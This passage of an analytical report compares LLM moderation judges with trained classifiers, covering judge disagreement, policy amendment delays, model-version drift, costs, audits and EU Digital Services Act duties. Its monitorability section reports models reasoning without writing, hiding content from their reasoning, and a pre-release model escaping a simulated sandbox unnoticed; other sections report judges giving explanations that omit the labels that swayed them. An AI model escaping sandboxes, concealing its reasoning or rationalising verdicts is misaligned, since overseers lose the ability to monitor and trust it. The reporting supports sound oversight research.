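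When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Both models had the same text and could cite a relevant part of it. Two of the researchers then reviewed the models' disagreements and often disagreed themselves. On posts disputed between "rude" and "safe", they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

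### Different judges, different readings

A flip test needs a correct answer under each policy. For a standard like clause 4, people may reasonably disagree about the correct answer, and models also give different answers.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models of that year OpenAI's full Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each model judged whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the answers.

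Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Average agreement was about 72%. If the judges had flagged answers at random at their average rate of 40%, they would have agreed on 0.40² + 0.60² = 52% of them. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

So the judges achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The researchers checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the text, not to mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the resulting curriculum violated the spec's factual accuracy requirement because it left out established science, while o3 allowed it because nothing in it was false. When another user asked how banks assess loans, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an educational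 example, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so adjusting a threshold would not have resolved their disagreements.

These figures overstate the problem for ordinary content, because Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, and most posts on a health forum don't. But an operator most needs the policy's exceptions and reasons in doubtful cases, and replacing one judge with another may change many of the verdicts in those cases even if the policy's text stays the same.

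*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses methods borrowed from law to try to reduce this kind of disagreement. The researchers took 56 rules from an early version of Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether real chatbot answers complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of the vaguest rules, including one that answers should show a desire only for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations.

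To measure the size of a disagreement, they used entropy. If a share p of the judges says that an answer complies, then

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

H is 0 when all the judges agree. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

Their first remedy was to tell every judge how to interpret the rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on the principles that courts use to read statutes. One was to read the rule narrowly and stay close to its words, and another was to read it broadly to serve its purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Judges with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

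The instructions also show that an operator who supplies only the rules leaves a lot undecided. Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, although most read a few rules narrowly. On the health forum, a broad reading of clause 1 would cover a post from a member who knows a pharmacist with pens for £90, but a narrow one might not. One sentence telling the judge which reading to use could settle many such posts.

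The second remedy was to redraft the rules. The researchers simulated 12 interpreters by giving one model each of the 12 instructions in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the system favoured those on which the interpreters disagreed least. One version of the method also penalised large changes to the text. The table shows shortened versions of the five redrafted rules, with average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

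| Original rule | Redrafted rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
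| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop in disagreement is large, and it held on conversations that the redrafting system had not used. But one model played all 12 interpreters, so the experiment doesn't show that different models would agree this closely.

The first redraft also changes what the rule requires. A literal judge could fail a pasta recipe under the original wording because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe passes under the new wording. This removes a source of needless disagreement, but also any duty to speak against torture when a user defends it. Most of the seven people who reviewed these redrafts saw no substantial change in meaning. The person responsible for the policy might disagree, and He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's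 author intended.

A trained classifier still depends on an interpretation of the policy. It would probably have learned different answers to the doubtful cases depending on whether Claude 4 Sonnet or o3 had labelled the examples. Its verdicts would be consistent, but the policy's owner might never learn that the text had allowed a different reading. Running two judges on the same posts reveals such cases, so the owner can decide them.

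The forum could also get its judges to agree more often by replacing clause 4 with a ban on any post that gives a way to contact a seller. Judges would find this easier to apply than deciding whether a reader could buy the medicine. But it would also block a post in which a member quotes a scam advert, including its contact details, to warn others.

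## What happens when the policy changes?

Suppose the health forum repeals clause 3 because too many sellers are posing as licensed pharmacies. Adverts from pharmacies are now forbidden, but the filter will keep allowing them until the forum updates the filter. The amendment delay is the time between the decision to change a policy and the day the filter enforces the change.

With a policy-reading judge, the forum can delete one line from the prompt, the advantage Palla and colleagues stress. But changing the filter is only part of amending the policy, and most of the other steps are the same under every design.

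| Step | Policy-reading judge | Fixed classifier | Library of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the new wording | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Consult experts or users | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Change the filter | Edit the prompt | Generate or relabel examples, retrain, set the threshold again | Find and relabel the affected cases, adjust their thresholds |
| Test the amended clause | Needed | Needed | Needed |
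| Retest the other clauses | Needed, because an edit can change unrelated verdicts | Needed, because all the weights may have changed | Needed for posts that resemble the relabelled cases |
| Deploy | New prompt | New model | Updated library |

With a classifier, the forum also has to produce data and retrain. Producing the data for the repeal of clause 3 is easy if the annotators recorded which clause decided each post, since the forum can look up the pharmacy adverts and reverse their labels. If they recorded only "allowed" or "forbidden", someone has to search 10,000 training posts for about five adverts, and the forum will probably have to generate more.

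Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) make the same point about judges in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, arguing that the speed of a change depends on how long people take to write the new prompt, evaluate it and try it out. They add that a model ranks its developer's instructions above the operator's, so an amendment that conflicts with the developer's instructions may not take effect. The paper reports no measurements, but tests of judges support the need for evaluation. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and committee notes to a policy, most of the verdicts that changed went from "safe" to "unsafe". A forum that records its amendment at the top of the prompt could therefore make the filter stricter by accident.

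### The Fable 5 biology classifier

The best-documented change to a trained filter is Anthropic's 2026 revision of its biology classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology queries blocked. In what Anthropic calls a fallback, the system passed these queries to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

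Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work in between:

1. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and added detailed exceptions for benign uses.
2. They asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the changes.
3. They developed new training data from the revised constitution.
4. They retrained the classifier.
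5. They verified that it would still generally block harmful and dual-use biology while allowing more benign requests.

After the change, users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and it could help doctors and nurses more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

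The amendment delay was at most 59 days, the time between the launch and the announcement. The delay starts when Anthropic decided to adopt the new boundary, but Anthropic gives no date for that decision. Users also had no access to Fable 5 for about 19 of the 59 days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

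The wide boundary was also deliberate. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic could have held the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Instead, it blocked nearly all biology, which gave other users the model sooner but also blocked harmless biology questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after benign requests.

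Anthropic calls the blocked harmless queries false positives, as they were for users, but many were probably correct decisions under a launch policy that was meant to be too broad. The 85% therefore measures how much less the system blocks after the revision, not how closely either classifier matched its own constitution. Anthropic gives no figure for how much harmful or dual-use content the new classifier misses.

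A policy-reading judge would have made steps 3 and 4 unnecessary. The new wording, the experts' comments and the verification would still have been needed, and these are hard to rush when a mistake could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic said in a statement about hidden safeguards, posted by Willison (2026) in June, that safeguards users can probe take time to get right. Anthropic doesn't break the several weeks down by step, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from retraining.

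A judge could also have let Anthropic test and release the exceptions one at a time. Every revision of a classifier requires a training run and a full set of tests, so it makes sense to collect many changes and release them together. An exception for interpreting lab results, which seems fairly easy to write, may then have to wait for a much harder one about toxins.

### A second classifier in under three weeks

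A cybersecurity classifier for the same model gives a second example of how long an update can take. The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier the company trained in response, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic announced the result on 30 June, 18 days after the controls took effect, and restored access the next day.

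So Anthropic can train and test a new classifier in less than three weeks, at least when its most capable model is unavailable until the work is done. If retraining the biology classifier took no longer than this, Anthropic probably spent most of the several weeks on the constitution and on getting the exceptions right. I am inferring this from only one other case, and the two amendments were quite different. The cybersecurity change blocked one more kind of behaviour, and Anthropic accepted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The biology change had to allow a wide range of requests without letting dangerous ones through.

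When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. If that reduction came from repairing the June classifier, the quick fix took under three weeks and the more precise version another two months.

OpenAI says its judge, Safety Reasoner, lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It doesn't say how long either takes, and it isn't clear whether the claim covers drafting and testing or only the final change. The claim is easy to believe for the final change, since editing a text takes minutes. But OpenAI also often starts a launch with strict policies and loosens them as it learns more about the risks, as Anthropic did with biology. Developers evidently start cautiously because they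 are uncertain about a new model, whatever kind of filter they use. A judge can shorten the time between learning that a policy is too strict and relaxing it.

*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare figure for a design between the two. It describes keeping classifiers current as a significant challenge because new threats emerge constantly. Google's system gives a language model each advert together with relevant examples it has retrieved and reasoning about them. The paper reports that the system can enforce against a new pattern of violation within days. This is faster than either of Anthropic's revisions, but adding a pattern to an existing advertising policy is also a smaller job than changing what biology is permitted.

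### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how many posts the amended clause decides. Suppose the health forum receives a million posts a day and clause 3 decides one in 2,000 of them, or 500 a day. If the classifier applies the old clause for 59 days after the repeal, it makes

500 × 59 = 29,500

wrong decisions, all of them adverts that it should have blocked. The forum shouldn't blame the classifier for all of these. If drafting and testing the repeal would have taken 14 days with a judge, the judge would have made 7,000 wrong decisions, so choosing a classifier cost the forum the other 22,500.

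This calculation assumes the classifier had learned clause 3. If it hadn't, and had been blocking pharmacies all along, those decisions become correct on the day the forum repeals the clause. An organisation that doesn't know how its classifier treats a clause therefore can't predict the effect of a delay in amending it.

While it retrains the classifier, the forum could reduce the damage by sending every post that mentions a pharmacy to a moderator, or to a judge with the new policy. This is practical for a repeal that affects posts that share an obvious feature. It would be much harder for a change to clause 4, which could affect almost any post about medicine.

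Old examples in a prompt can also cause a delay. In their test of new exemptions, Lu and colleagues gave a general model similar past cases with each post but left the labels on those cases unchanged. After the amendment, the model's average precision and recall fell from about 65% to about 54%. An organisation that puts examples in its judge's policy has to amend them along with the clauses.

### When people start writing differently

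A classifier can become outdated even if nobody amends the policy. Sellers on the health forum might stop writing "amoxicillin" and start writing "the pink ones". Clause 1 would still forbid the sale, but a classifier trained on last year's adverts may not recognise the new wording.

Researchers have repeatedly found that hate speech classifiers perform much worse on posts written long before or after the ones they trained on, according to the review of earlier work in *HALTT* (2026). *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a classifier for detecting attacks on AI models declined more slowly, and kept it up to date by regularly retraining it on its own labels. This saves human work when only the content has changed, but it can't teach the classifier an amendment to the policy, because its labels still follow the old version.

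A judge can have the same problem, since a language model also learns how people write from text of a particular period. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech in two scenarios of changing language, and argues that static benchmarks miss the effect. But a judge is easier to fix once someone notices the new expression. The forum can add a sentence to the policy explaining that "the pink ones" often means amoxicillin, while a classifier's operator has to find or generate posts that use the phrase.

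Finding and labelling such posts may now take much less work than it used to. Google Research (2025) published a method for cutting training data by a factor of up to 10,000. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) explains in a summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, that the method concentrates expert labelling on cases near the decision boundary, where models struggle. Researchers replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher than when it was trained on the larger dataset.

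The reduction in those experiments was a few hundredfold, and the 10,000-fold figure is for Google's production systems. Even so, at the 300 expert labels a week assumed earlier for the forum, 450 labels would take a week and a half, while 10,000 would take nearly eight months. The method is less certain to help with an amended exception. It looks for cases that are difficult for the current model, and the model may be very confident about a pharmacy advert that the policy allowed until yesterday. The forum would have to tell the labellers where the policy had changed.

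### When someone replaces the model

The third kind of drift mainly affects judges. Some verdicts change when the operator moves to a newer model, or when the company that runs the model updates it, even though the policy and the posts stay the same. This can happen often, because AI companies release new models every few months and withdraw old ones.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gave old and new versions of a model the same prompt and compared which items each ranked in its top 30%. After the researchers subtracted the variation between runs of the same version, the difference between versions was 11.9 percentage points for a pair of Qwen models, 13.8 for Mistral and 34.8 for Gemma. An operator also could not have predicted whether a new model would be stricter. A more capable DeepSeek model was more lenient than the one it replaced, while switching from one GPT model to another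 made judgments of the same items stricter.

If a new judge scores everything a point lower, the operator can lower the threshold by a point. But if the new judge ranks the items differently, no single threshold will reproduce the old decisions. There is some evidence that new judges do more than shift every score by the same amount. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how AI reviews of scientific papers change between model versions, describes related work by Zhang and Yang (2026). In two of the three model series they studied, most score changes of at least one point between versions came with a change in the defects the judge cited.

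These judges gave scores rather than applying a moderation policy, but differences between moderation judges support the same conclusion. Majumdar and colleagues found that models given the same Bluesky policy agreed on most posts and differed systematically on the rest. Gemini 3.5 often chose "rude", and sometimes "safe", for posts that Gemma 4 labelled "intolerance" or "threat". An operator who switched from Gemma 4 to Gemini 3.5 would have relaxed part of the policy without changing its wording.

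The operator might also have to redo any work on the policy's wording for a new judge. In Weng and colleagues' tests, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of items when given the same ones, but rewording the policy mostly changed their verdicts on different items. For every pair, fewer than 20% of the items that changed for either judge changed for both. If the forum has spent a month finding a phrasing of clause 4 that its current judge applies well, it can't assume that the next judge will apply that phrasing equally well.

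A fixed classifier avoids this problem only if its operator keeps the weights. Many organisations instead used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored the toxicity of comments since 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The published definition read much the same in 2018 and 2023, although the classifier changed several times in between.

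In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper's text says 49%), and the average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. A website that had kept its threshold at 0.5 would have started allowing nearly half of the comments of this kind that it used to block.

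Some of these changes were probably improvements. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that a toxicity classifier has to change as slurs and coded language do. But they object that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a full record of changes or a way to keep using an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates to a mailing list but warned that it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained why one method's toxicity score had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. Rescoring the answers on a public benchmark that had been running for about six months changed the rank of 24 of its 37 models.

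Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with migration. Everyone who still uses the model will have to replace it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so an organisation can compare a new filter's results with the old ones on the same material.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and scoring them again at regular intervals, which would suit any filter an organisation doesn't fully control. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, a random set of 300 posts has a 95% chance of including at least one whose verdict changes (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, the operator needs a larger set, or several runs, to tell an update from noise. As in other tests, clauses that rarely apply, such as clause 3, need their own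 test posts.

An operator that runs its own copy of an open-weight judge can keep the same weights indefinitely, just as it can with a classifier. But it then misses the improvements in newer models, and its judge gradually becomes outdated as the way people write changes.

### When retraining pays for itself

Kaplow's argument favours a classifier when a platform makes enough decisions between amendments. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how many that takes. Let n be the number of decisions a year, c_J the cost of each decision by a judge and c_F the cost of each by a classifier. If the platform amends its policy k times a year and each retraining costs R, the classifier is cheaper when

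n(c_J − c_F) > kR.

The formula leaves out drafting, consultation and testing, on the assumption that these cost the same under both designs. Suppose a judge costs $0.001 per decision, a classifier costs $0.00001, and the platform retrains 12 times a year at $50,000 each time. These prices are only illustrative. The break-even point is then

n = 600,000 / 0.00099 ≈ 606 million decisions a year.

With a million posts a day, the health forum makes 365 million decisions a year. Over that year, a judge would cost it $365,000, and a classifier would cost about $604,000, nearly all of it for retraining. The classifier would be cheaper if the forum amended its policy seven or fewer times a year. At these prices, a service as large as Perspective API at its peak would pay about $182 million a year for a judge and about $2.4 million for a classifier retrained monthly.

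Both costs are changing. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that their policy-reading model, CoPE, is about 1% of the size of leading models and runs on a single graphics card. If a small judge like this cut the cost per decision to $0.0001, the break-even point would rise to about 6.7 billion decisions a year. If retraining instead fell to $5,000 because it needed fewer labels, and the judge stayed at its original price, the break-even point would fall to about 61 million.

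The formula also ignores the cost of wrong decisions during the delay. If each amendment leads to E additional wrong decisions, and each of them costs the platform v, the condition becomes

n(c_J − c_F) > k(R + vE).

If each of the 22,500 additional errors from the repeal of clause 3 costs $1, the break-even point rises from 606 million to about 879 million decisions. A dollar may be far too high a cost for leaving up a pharmacy advert and far too low for removing an appeal for insulin, so an organisation should estimate v separately for each clause.

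A mixed design changes the comparison more than any of these adjustments. Suppose a classifier screens every post and passes 5.5% of them to a judge, the share that Anthropic's probe passes to its second classifier. Each post then costs $0.00001 + 0.055 × $0.001 = $0.000065 on average, or about $24,000 a year for the forum. Amendments that affect only the judge require no retraining. If one amendment a year extended the policy to posts that the classifier didn't pass on, the forum would pay another $50,000 to retrain it, for a total of about $74,000. The mixed design would stay cheaper than a judge alone unless seven or more amendments a year required retraining the classifier.

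## Can outsiders check and contest the decisions?

When the health forum blocks a post, its staff can look at the prompt, the training data and the logs. The member who wrote the post usually can't, and neither can a journalist or a regulator. These outsiders may want to read the policy, check whether the filter enforces it, or learn which clause decided a particular case. An operator can provide one of these without the others. For example, Anthropic published the constitution for its chemical weapons classifier, but a chemist whose question is blocked doesn't learn which part of it the question supposedly violated.

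An operator can publish its policy whichever filter it uses, but the published policy is more useful to outsiders with some filters than with others. If the forum runs an open-weight judge and publishes its policy and settings, anyone can run the same judge on the same text.

| Design | What the published policy gives an outsider | How to check enforcement | What the filter can offer as grounds |
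|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | What the training should have taught | Run test posts | A score, perhaps with a category |
| Policy-reading judge | The text the judge receives | Run test posts, then change clauses and run them again | A clause and written reasons |
| Library of decided cases | What moderators should have applied | Run test posts | The past decisions that settled the vote |

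### Does the cited clause affect the verdict?

The judge seems to give outsiders the best grounds for contesting a decision, since it can cite a clause and explain how it applies. *LPG*'s model names the violated clause partly so that operators can audit its decisions. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the clause it named affected its verdicts. The model identified the right clause 91% to 95% of the time. But its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the same conduct, a problem an auditor would have missed by checking only the citations.

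Sadhu and colleagues call this rule blindness. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within ninety days. A safety model correctly flags a company that kept data for 400 days, but still flags it after the researchers remove the rule.

The study's benchmark combines two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the right answer. The health forum could do the same with two versions of its policy, one that lets only pharmacies sell medicines and one that lets only private members sell them. Given one advert from a pharmacy and one from a private member, each version allows one and forbids the other. A filter that looks only at the advert, or only at the policy, gets two of the four combinations right. None of the fast detectors in the study passed this kind of test, but step-by-step reasoning did.

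A good score on many public benchmarks gives an outsider little reason to think that a judge applies the policy it receives. On four of the seven benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues checked, a simple model based on word counts could separate violations from acceptable cases without receiving the policy. On DynaBench, which several developers of policy-reading judges have used, this model ranked a random violation above a random acceptable case about 98% of the time.

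### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A judge can depend on the policy and still explain its decision misleadingly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the text that determined the result. A rationalisation cites features that had no effect, though it may be just as persuasive. Since nobody can observe a model's real reasons directly, the paper proposes testing explanations indirectly by keeping the evidence the same, changing something irrelevant, and checking whether the decision or the explanation changes.

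Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six language models this way. Each model chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped them. When they swapped the dates on factual questions, the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the rate changed by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the labels either.

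The open models Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations on factual questions, but in 0% and 5% on creative writing. A judge's explanations may therefore mention an influence in one kind of case and omit it in another. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a similar experiment that found no acknowledgements.

These models are old, and each test used only 100 pairs of answers. The output format also put the choice before the reason, so the reason couldn't have helped produce the choice. A judge that reasons first may do better, and a written policy leaves the judge less freedom than a request to pick the better story. The results should still concern operators who ask for a verdict and then a justification, as Majumdar and colleagues did when they collected citations from their judges.

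An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose spelling mistakes make the forum's judge slightly more likely to block an offer of medicine. An explanation that mentions only the offer is incomplete but still gives the member the main reason. If the judge would have allowed the same offer with correct spelling, the omission is much more serious, because the member has good grounds for an appeal but can't discover them.

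*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety models that recognise a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, or that block content after reasoning that supports allowing it. A member who could read the reasoning could cite the contradiction in an appeal. The researchers trained a model to contradict itself less often, and they intend its explanations to serve as an audit trail.

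But the model that wrote the training explanations had already been given the correct verdicts, as had the teacher in *LPG*. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it teaches a model to argue well for a verdict, which is also what a rationalising judge does. An auditor can count a contradiction against a judge, but consistent reasons don't prove that those reasons produced the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' tests, another training method produced more consistent explanations but slightly less accurate verdicts.

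### Newer models can decide without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 on how well people can oversee frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One is models' need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested managed only six-minute problems.

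Deciding whether a post offers medicine for sale is presumably much easier than that, so a capable judge may reach a verdict before it writes anything, even if the operator asks for reasoning first.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI had called the lack of this ability reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November 2026, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it warned that its two measures were imperfect.

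The models AISI tested still struggled to keep content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long. That gives little reassurance about moderation, where a judge may write only a few hundred words about a post. But AISI had told the models what to omit, and a forum's judge normally has no such instruction and no obvious reason to hide anything.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning work better than monitors that examine only its actions, and that longer reasoning generally tells them more. Relying on actions alone has also become riskier for filters that supervise AI agents. When AISI's monitor saw only actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. (This was a pre-release version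 with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs.)

An auditor can test a judge's stated reason. If the forum's judge blocked the post about £90 pens with the explanation that the pharmacist isn't a licensed pharmacy, the auditor can add proof of a licence and run the post again. If the verdict stays the same, either there was another reason for it or the stated one wasn't important.

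### Testing without reasons

Reasons matter less if outsiders can test the filter thoroughly, and a classifier is much easier to test on a large scale. Majumdar and colleagues report that running GPT-5.6 on 4,000 posts cost up to $63. At that price, testing ten million posts would cost about $157,500, compared with $100 for a classifier at the $0.00001 per decision assumed earlier. The classifier also needs to process each post only once, because its scores don't vary between runs.

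Outsiders have learned a good deal from scores alone. For example, Pozzobon and colleagues found that Perspective API had become more lenient. But they needed access to the filter. This kind of study is slow on a forum that shows members only "blocked" or "published", and the forum may suspend the accounts used for it.

The classifier's low running cost is most useful for tests that need no new labels, such as looking for changes between versions or for attacks that produce answers everyone agrees are forbidden. Testing whether a filter respects an exception requires someone with authority over the policy to decide the correct label for each post, and nobody will do that for ten million posts. Testing even GPT-5.6 on 1,200 carefully labelled posts would cost only about $19, so the classifier's lower running cost hardly matters there.

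### An audit for each clause

A clause-by-clause audit would work as follows:

1. For each clause, an auditor collects or writes posts whose correct label depends on that clause, including near misses that it doesn't cover.
2. The person responsible for the policy labels them without seeing the filter's verdicts.
3. The auditor runs the filter and counts wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed posts separately for each clause.
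4. If the filter is a judge, the auditor also removes or reverses the clause and checks that the verdicts change.
5. The auditor repeats the test after every retraining, threshold change, policy edit or change of judge model.

This is close to the independent test cases that Citron proposed for benefits software. The number of posts follows from a short calculation. If the filter's true error rate on a clause is e, the probability that it makes no errors on n independent cases is

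(1 − e)ⁿ.

A filter with a 1% error rate would get all 300 cases right with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. If the filter does get them all right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on the clause is below about 1%. A single mistake would raise that limit to about 1.6%. The forum has four clauses, so testing them all takes 1,200 cases.

The 95% confidence level applies to each clause separately. To be 95% confident about all four together, the auditor would need about 440 cases per clause, or 1,760 in total. The limit on the error rate also covers both kinds of error combined. If 150 of the cases for clause 3 are adverts from licensed pharmacies and 150 are from sellers who only sound like pharmacies, finding no errors puts the upper limit at about 2% for each group.

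The cases have to be independent, which 300 paraphrases of one advert are not. They also need to resemble the posts the forum receives, because a low error rate on invented pharmacy adverts doesn't guarantee a low error rate on real ones. Even correct labels may be disputed. Song and colleagues point out that people can easily misjudge a correctly labelled case when a small clause changes the answer. In their quality check, reviewers saw the intended label and could report it as wrong or the case as ambiguous. An audit should allow this too, and report ambiguous cases separately, since they reflect a problem with the policy, not the filter.

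Labelling the forum's 1,200 cases would take a month at 300 expert labels a week. The auditor can run the same cases again after retraining with almost no extra work, but only if engineers haven't used them to improve the filter, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to keep them. The log of prompt changes that Palla and colleagues recommend would also help outside reviewers establish which version of a policy was used to decide a disputed case.

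A full audit of a long policy can take years. Majumdar and colleagues' version of Bluesky's policy has 177 rules, so an audit with 300 cases per rule would require labelling 53,100 cases, which would take more than three years at the same rate. An auditor who accepted a limit of 10% would need only 29 cases per rule, about 17 weeks' work, and could save the larger samples for the rules where mistakes do the most harm.

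Outsiders can't tell from an overall accuracy figure what kinds of mistakes a filter makes. Of Majumdar and colleagues' 1,000 random posts, only 27 were unsafe. Bluesky's own system caught 12% of those and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were safe. Yet each made about 24 mistakes, so both were about 97.6% accurate. A filter that blocked nothing would have been 97.3% accurate, beating GPT-5.6, which caught 58% of the unsafe posts but was about 95% accurate. Mistakes on Clause 3, which decides one forum post in 2,000, would affect overall accuracy even less.

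### What EU law requires

In the European Union, users of many online services have a legal right to reasons. Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires services to set out in their terms any restrictions they impose on users' content and to describe their moderation tools, including automated ones. Services must also take users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce those terms. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that this could in principle bring fundamental rights into disputes between platforms and their users, if it is put into practice within the framework of European and international human rights standards.

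Article 17 covers individual decisions by hosting services, which store content for their users. A service that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the terms must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). If the service relies on its terms, according to the copy of the text in *Article 17*, the statement must refer to the contractual ground and explain why the content is incompatible with it. The statement must also mention any use of automated means and the options for redress. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement's purpose as helping users understand and potentially challenge moderation decisions.

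A score of 0.97 doesn't meet these requirements, because it provides neither a ground for the decision nor an explanation. The forum could get closer by training a separate classifier for each prohibition, so that a high score at least pointed to clause 1. It could then attach a standard explanation, such as "This post offers prescription medicine for sale." But the member who quoted a scam advert to warn others would get the same explanation, even though it would be false in that case.

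A moderator or a judge could write the statement explaining a decision after the classifier has acted. If they look at the post afresh and can reverse the decision, they are making a new one with its own reasons, but if they can only explain the result, they are justifying a score.

A judge that cites clause 1 and explains how the post breaks it meets the formal requirements of Article 17 much more easily. Its statement could still be challenged over the words "ground relied on" if tests showed that the judge would have blocked the post without clause 1. It is uncertain whether a court would examine the statement this way, but a platform that had run flip tests would be better able to defend it.

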